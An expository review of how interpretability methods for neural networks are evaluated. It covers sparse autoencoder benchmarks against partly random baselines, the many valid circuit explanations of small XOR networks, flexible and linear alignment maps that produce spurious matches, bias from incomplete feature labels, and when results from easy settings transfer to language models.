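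SCR and TPP can therefore be used to distinguish a trained SAE from a useless one, but not to rank trained SAEs, which is what researchers need them for. SAEBench had already reported that SAEs trained on a language model with random weights scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the finished model, which was a reason to doubt the metric. Karvonen and colleagues cautioned against reading much into this result, because probes on the random model were less accurate to begin with.

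### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues used a more demanding comparison, in which they fixed some of an SAE's weights at random values and trained the rest. If a score certifies that an SAE has learned real features, they argued, a fully trained SAE should do far better than these baselines. They used three:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, but training still determines when each unit fires.
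- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- The frozen encoder computes each unit's activation from random weights, while training sets the thresholds and the decoder.

The closest baselines nearly matched trained SAEs on automated interpretation (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). But no single baseline achieved all of these. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

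| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one unit | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder's result on sparse probing is unsurprising, because shuffling a decoder doesn't change that score. The encoder paired with it was fully trained, so its units could learn to fire on real concepts. The frozen encoder is a better test of sparse probing, and it scored 0.64. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a probe that reads a single number from the language model's own activations, without an SAE, scores about 0.65 in the same layer. The trained SAE beats that probe by only about 0.07, so the frozen decoder, which scores 0.03 below the trained SAE, loses a large part of that advantage.

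The soft-frozen decoder is a more serious challenge, because it matched the trained SAE on RAVEL, which does depend on the decoder. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of the decoder's 73,728 random directions starting within reach of a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But the directions are less random than this suggests, because a direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Training could therefore give every unit a substantial component along a real feature.

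Tightening the limit to 0.95 allows a similarity of at most about 0.31 with such a feature. The RAVEL score then fell to 0.68, still close to the trained SAE's 0.72. A small learned component seems to be enough for a good score, so a high one can't show that an SAE's directions closely match the model's features.

RAVEL was less informative in the other layers and models tested, because even the trained SAEs scored close to 0.5, the score for a swap with no effect. In layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the baselines 0.49 to 0.51. In Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs scored 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52.

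Across all the layers and models, trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The others showed no significant difference, but with three seeds per comparison, this doesn't show that the SAEs and baselines were equally good.

Korznikov and colleagues found that even when probes could use five units, the best baseline's accuracy was only 3 to 8% lower than the trained SAE's in relative terms (0.85 against 0.87 in the closest case). They use this result to answer a possible defence of SAEs, that they represent concepts with groups of units and so tests of single units miss what they have learned. They also point out that researchers usually label and steer units one at a time. They criticise the scores but do not conclude that SAEs fail to learn real features.

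### Better SAEs and useful SAEs

Even sae-probes, the most reliable score in the audit, only ranks SAEs against one another. Kantamneni and colleagues originally collected its datasets to test whether SAEs improve on simpler methods. They compared probes on SAE units with five kinds of ordinary probe on activations from Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best method and measured its performance on new examples, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without.

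With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more when data were scarce, since a probe built on a few meaningful units should need fewer examples. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and found no improvement on average at any size. SAE probes also did no better when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse than logistic regression when the test examples differed from the training data, such as when they were in another language.

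## What can be inferred when the mechanism is ambiguous or partly hidden

Benchmark scores rest on assumptions that can be false and that the scores don't test. Researchers who mark down every answer that differs from a reference circuit assume that the network has only one correct explanation. Those who score features against a partial list of labels assume that the missing labels don't distort the result. And those who dismiss a method because it failed on a toy network assume that a language model would be at least as hard for it.

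### Thousands of explanations for one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tried to list every valid explanation of a tiny network that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output.

They first looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network with everything else removed, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate by choosing a cut-off that splits its activations into 0s and 1s. An interpretation counted as valid if the gates were consistent with one another all the way to the output. The circuits had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

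Next, they started with two formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values. They found 159 ways to assign these values to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each formula. A perfect score therefore wasn't enough to determine which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried it out.

Some of this ambiguity can be explained using a second network of the same size, in which one circuit had 24 valid interpretations. In all of them, one first-layer neuron computes NAND (0 only when both inputs are 1) and another computes NOR (1 only when both inputs are 0), but half the interpretations swap the two neurons' roles. Both assignments are valid because each neuron's activation falls as more inputs are 1, so the gate depends on where the cut-off is placed. For one of the neurons, a cut-off of 0.321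 separates "no inputs are 1" from the other cases, which gives NOR, while a cut-off of −0.003 separates "both inputs are 1" from the other cases, which gives NAND. Because the neuron distinguishes three cases and a gate has only two outputs, a richer description could replace both readings, for example that the neuron counts the inputs that are 1.

The 85 circuits must also overlap heavily, since the network has only six hidden neurons. But Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation. When they varied the width of the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. When they increased the number of gates a network was trained on from one to four, the number of explanations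 fell, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

### How further experiments reduce the ambiguity

Some of the competing explanations predict different results for an experiment that nobody has run yet. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a minimal case. Units A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The table compares the full network with three proposed circuits, in which any unit outside the circuit is fixed at 0.

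| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful on ordinary inputs. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, which no general preference can break because the two units are identical. The last two columns show interchange interventions, which only the circuit with both units passes.

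Adding experiments can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, but it may still leave more than one. In the XOR network, more than one algorithm passed every interchange intervention. In a large network, researchers also don't know in advance which interventions would distinguish the remaining explanations.

### The same problem in language models

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but several signs suggest that the ambiguity is not limited to toy networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear at larger scales should show why.

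*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The proof relies partly on counting. Suppose each of 20 components adds between 0 and 1 to a model's margin for the right answer. There are 1,048,576 subsets of these components but only 20,001 possible totals to the nearest thousandth, so on average more than 50 subsets share each total. The totals don't have to match exactly, because any large enough margin gives the same answer. A circuit has to match the model on many inputs, which makes such coincidences rarer, but the number of subsets doubles with every added component.

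Experiments have given conflicting results on how much the differences between circuits matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different structures but the same function in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. If that is typical, a benchmark could accept any of them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that researchers make when they look for a circuit, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. A benchmark that accepted all of those circuits would be accepting different claims about the model.

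The amount of ambiguity also depends on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

### An alignment for any algorithm

Tests that match an algorithm's variables to a network depend on an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. Some of these coordinates stand for the algorithm's variables. The researcher swaps those coordinates between two inputs and converts the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, but the underlying theory allows any reversible function.

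Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with almost any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
- Every input produces different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
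- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Because no two inputs share the same activations, a complicated enough map can in effect identify the input, compute the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and output activations that produce this answer. This can work even if the network represents none of the algorithm's intermediate steps. MIB raises a similar concern about flexible maps and the carry variable.

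Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, and the algorithm had a single variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had near-perfect accuracy throughout the model's training. The theorem doesn't cover the random models or the early training steps, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

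The maps also worked on held-out sentences, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem. They failed when the test sentences used names absent from training.

A flexible map can also change conclusions about where a network stores a variable. In a small network that compares two pairs of objects, rotations were much less accurate in the third layer than in earlier ones, which made the variables seem harder to access there. With a flexible map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer.

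### Restricting the map

Most researchers allow only rotations or other linear maps. This excludes the maps in the proof, but it assumes that networks store variables along directions, which is something researchers want to test. In the Pythia experiment, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance more closely than the accuracy of flexible maps did. Sutter and colleagues took this as intuitive support for linear maps but could not justify the intuition formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task.

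Linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a map can combine two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that controls the output. For example, suppose x is 1 when a sum has a carry and −1 when it doesn't, but later layers ignore x. A second quantity, y, is 0 on ordinary inputs, but raising it above 1 adds ten to the answer, and lowering it below −1 subtracts ten.

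Now suppose the map replaces y with v = y − x, which is a reversible linear change. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry, so x = 1, y = 0 and v = −1. The researcher swaps in x = −1 from 18 + 11, which has no carry, and leaves v unchanged. Converting back gives y = v + x = −2, so the answer drops to 81. The answer would also drop to 81 if the network used a carry, but here the link between x and y exists only in the map.

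Sutter and colleagues found this arrangement in Llama-3.1 8B, using a rotation followed by a linear change to just two coordinates. This map transferred the carry more reliably than a rotation alone. Removing both coordinates lowered the model's accuracy on sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Models can compensate for missing parts, so this doesn't prove the two coordinates are unused. But the same kind of map could also make the carry change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would do. In another model, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

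Restricting the map further, to rotations, makes such matches harder to create, but Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can still produce them under stricter conditions.

### Accepting several explanations

Researchers could also accept more than one explanation of the same network. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. If researchers want explanations in order to predict and control a network, several may work equally well.

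*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one. Before anyone intervenes on A or B in the two-unit example, the correct report is that either unit is enough. A benchmark with only A in its answer key would wrongly fail a method that returned B. Even someone who believes that each network has one true algorithm needs evidence that rules out the alternatives.

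Benchmark designers can respond to this ambiguity by scoring an explanation on its predictions about interventions, as MIB does, and accepting that different explanations may score equally well. Alternatively, they can build networks with fewer possible explanations, as InterpBench does by penalising any effect from components outside the circuit.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply to the proof about unrestricted maps. They accept that a network implements any algorithm that some map can align with it, since the map gives researchers control over the network, but they deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation. Researchers rarely want to explain only the behaviour they have already recorded, so a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs. By this standard, the maps that failed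 on new names gave poor explanations.

### Scores from incomplete labels

Even when there is one right answer, benchmark makers may know only part of it. Suppose a network uses 20 features, and researchers have labelled 8 of them. Method A returns 10 candidates. Of these, 6 match labels, 3 are real but unlabelled, and 1 is false. Method B also returns 10, but 7 match labels and 3 are false.

| | Method A | Method B |
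|---|---|---|
| Labelled features found | 6 | 7 |
| Real but unlabelled features found | 3 | 0 |
| False features | 1 | 3 |
| Measured precision | 6/10 = 0.60 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| True precision | 9/10 = 0.90 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Measured recall | 6/8 = 0.75 | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| True recall | 9/20 = 0.45 | 7/20 = 0.35 |

The labels make method A's precision look lower than it is and its recall look higher. They also reverse the ranking, since method B's measured scores are better even though method A's true scores are.

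Precision is too low because the benchmark counts every unlabelled feature as false. Researchers could instead treat the four unlabelled candidates from method A as unknown and report that precision is between 0.60 and 1. They could then narrow this range by testing them with interventions. Interventions have already shown, for instance, that GPT-2's first MLP matters for the sentences about Mary and John, although the proposed circuit leaves it out.

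Recall is harder to correct, because it depends on features that nobody has found. If w is the share of real features that have labels, then

true recall = w × (recall on labelled features) + (1 − w) × (recall on unlabelled features)

Method A's recall over all 20 features is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45. Measured recall is accurate only if the method finds labelled and unlabelled features at the same rate. This would be true on average if researchers had chosen the labelled features at random. With random labelling, a method that found 9 of the 20 features would find six or more of the eight labelled ones only about 4% of the time. A gap as large as method A's therefore suggests that researchers were more likely to label certain features. This is likely in practice, because people label what they already know how to look for, and methods may find those features most easily.

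Researchers could measure this bias on a synthetic benchmark such as SynthSAEBench by hiding the labels for all but the most common features and checking whether the ranking of methods stays the same.

A match with a label can be misleading too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model and a dataset in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that responds to men would match the label "doctor" perfectly. A researcher might then conclude that the model is biased and chooses a masculine word because of the person's profession, when it is only expressing the person's gender. Adding more labels would not help unless the data also included female doctors or men with other jobs.

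### When failure in an easy setting carries over

The argument behind a lower-bound test such as SynthSAEBench has two premises:

1. The method fails in the easy setting.
2. The hard setting is at least as difficult in every respect that matters to the method.

If a method fails in an easy setting, and the hard setting is at least as hard for that method, then the method will fail in the hard setting too. The benchmark tests only the first premise. The second often seems obvious because the easy setting is smaller and people understand it better, but the method may depend on some other property of the setting.

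The way researchers build a benchmark can create its own difficulties. For example, InterpBench's networks have very small gradients, which hinder attribution patching. The heavy overlap between SynthSAEBench's features may be another such difficulty.

An easy setting can also lack regularities that a method could use. Suppose a method finds features for kinds of animal by looking for directions close to the "animal" direction. It would do no better than chance on SynthSAEBench, where the directions are random, but it could work well on language models if they represent related features with similar directions.

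Anyone who concludes from the XOR results that explanations of language models are ambiguous is likewise assuming that ambiguity doesn't decrease in more realistic networks. Méloux and colleagues found that ambiguity increased with the size of the network but decreased with the number of tasks. A language model is much larger than their networks and does far more tasks, so we can't tell from the toy results alone which effect is stronger.

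Failure in an easy setting is still informative. If a method is claimed to recover features whenever they are sparse and linear, one dataset of such features on which it fails refutes the claim, even if language models differ from that dataset. To show that the method is at fault, researchers can check that another method succeeds on the same data, as linear probes do on SynthSAEBench. They can also change one suspected cause at a time, for instance by stopping the training of InterpBench's networks earlier, while the gradients are larger, to see whether attribution patching improves.

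### Evidence that success transfers

Success in an easy setting is weaker evidence about a hard one. Researchers can generalize from it only if they assume that the hard setting is no more difficult in any respect that matters, but they chose the easy setting because it was easier. For example, reading variables one number at a time works on compiled transformers but not on trained ones.

Results can fail to transfer even within one model. Lee and colleagues describe an SAE that found a feature for refusing requests in chat conversations, but the feature did not generalise to web text. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that replacing the examples of a concept with others that mean the same can lead to a substantially different circuit.

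One good test of a benchmark would be to use it to rank several methods, publish the ranking, and then compare the methods on language models. Including more methods would make the test stronger, because a ranking of three would match by luck one time in six, and a ranking of five one time in 120. The comparison on language models would also need a score that doesn't depend on the benchmark's assumptions, such as how well each method predicts the effects of new interventions.

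A method that seems to succeed on a language model should also do better there than on randomised copies of the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test. If B is the number of randomised networks, then

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper applied the test to probes that use BERT's activations to predict whether a film review is positive. The probes beat random guessing in every layer, but they did not do significantly better in any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

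For a single explanation, the equivalent of transfer is correctly predicting behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues propose that reproducing the model's particular errors is a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. If the child really compares the two relations, the ability should extend to a pair of arrows, and failure would show that the explanation was too general. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues as evidence that this approach can work for language models. In that study, variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes.
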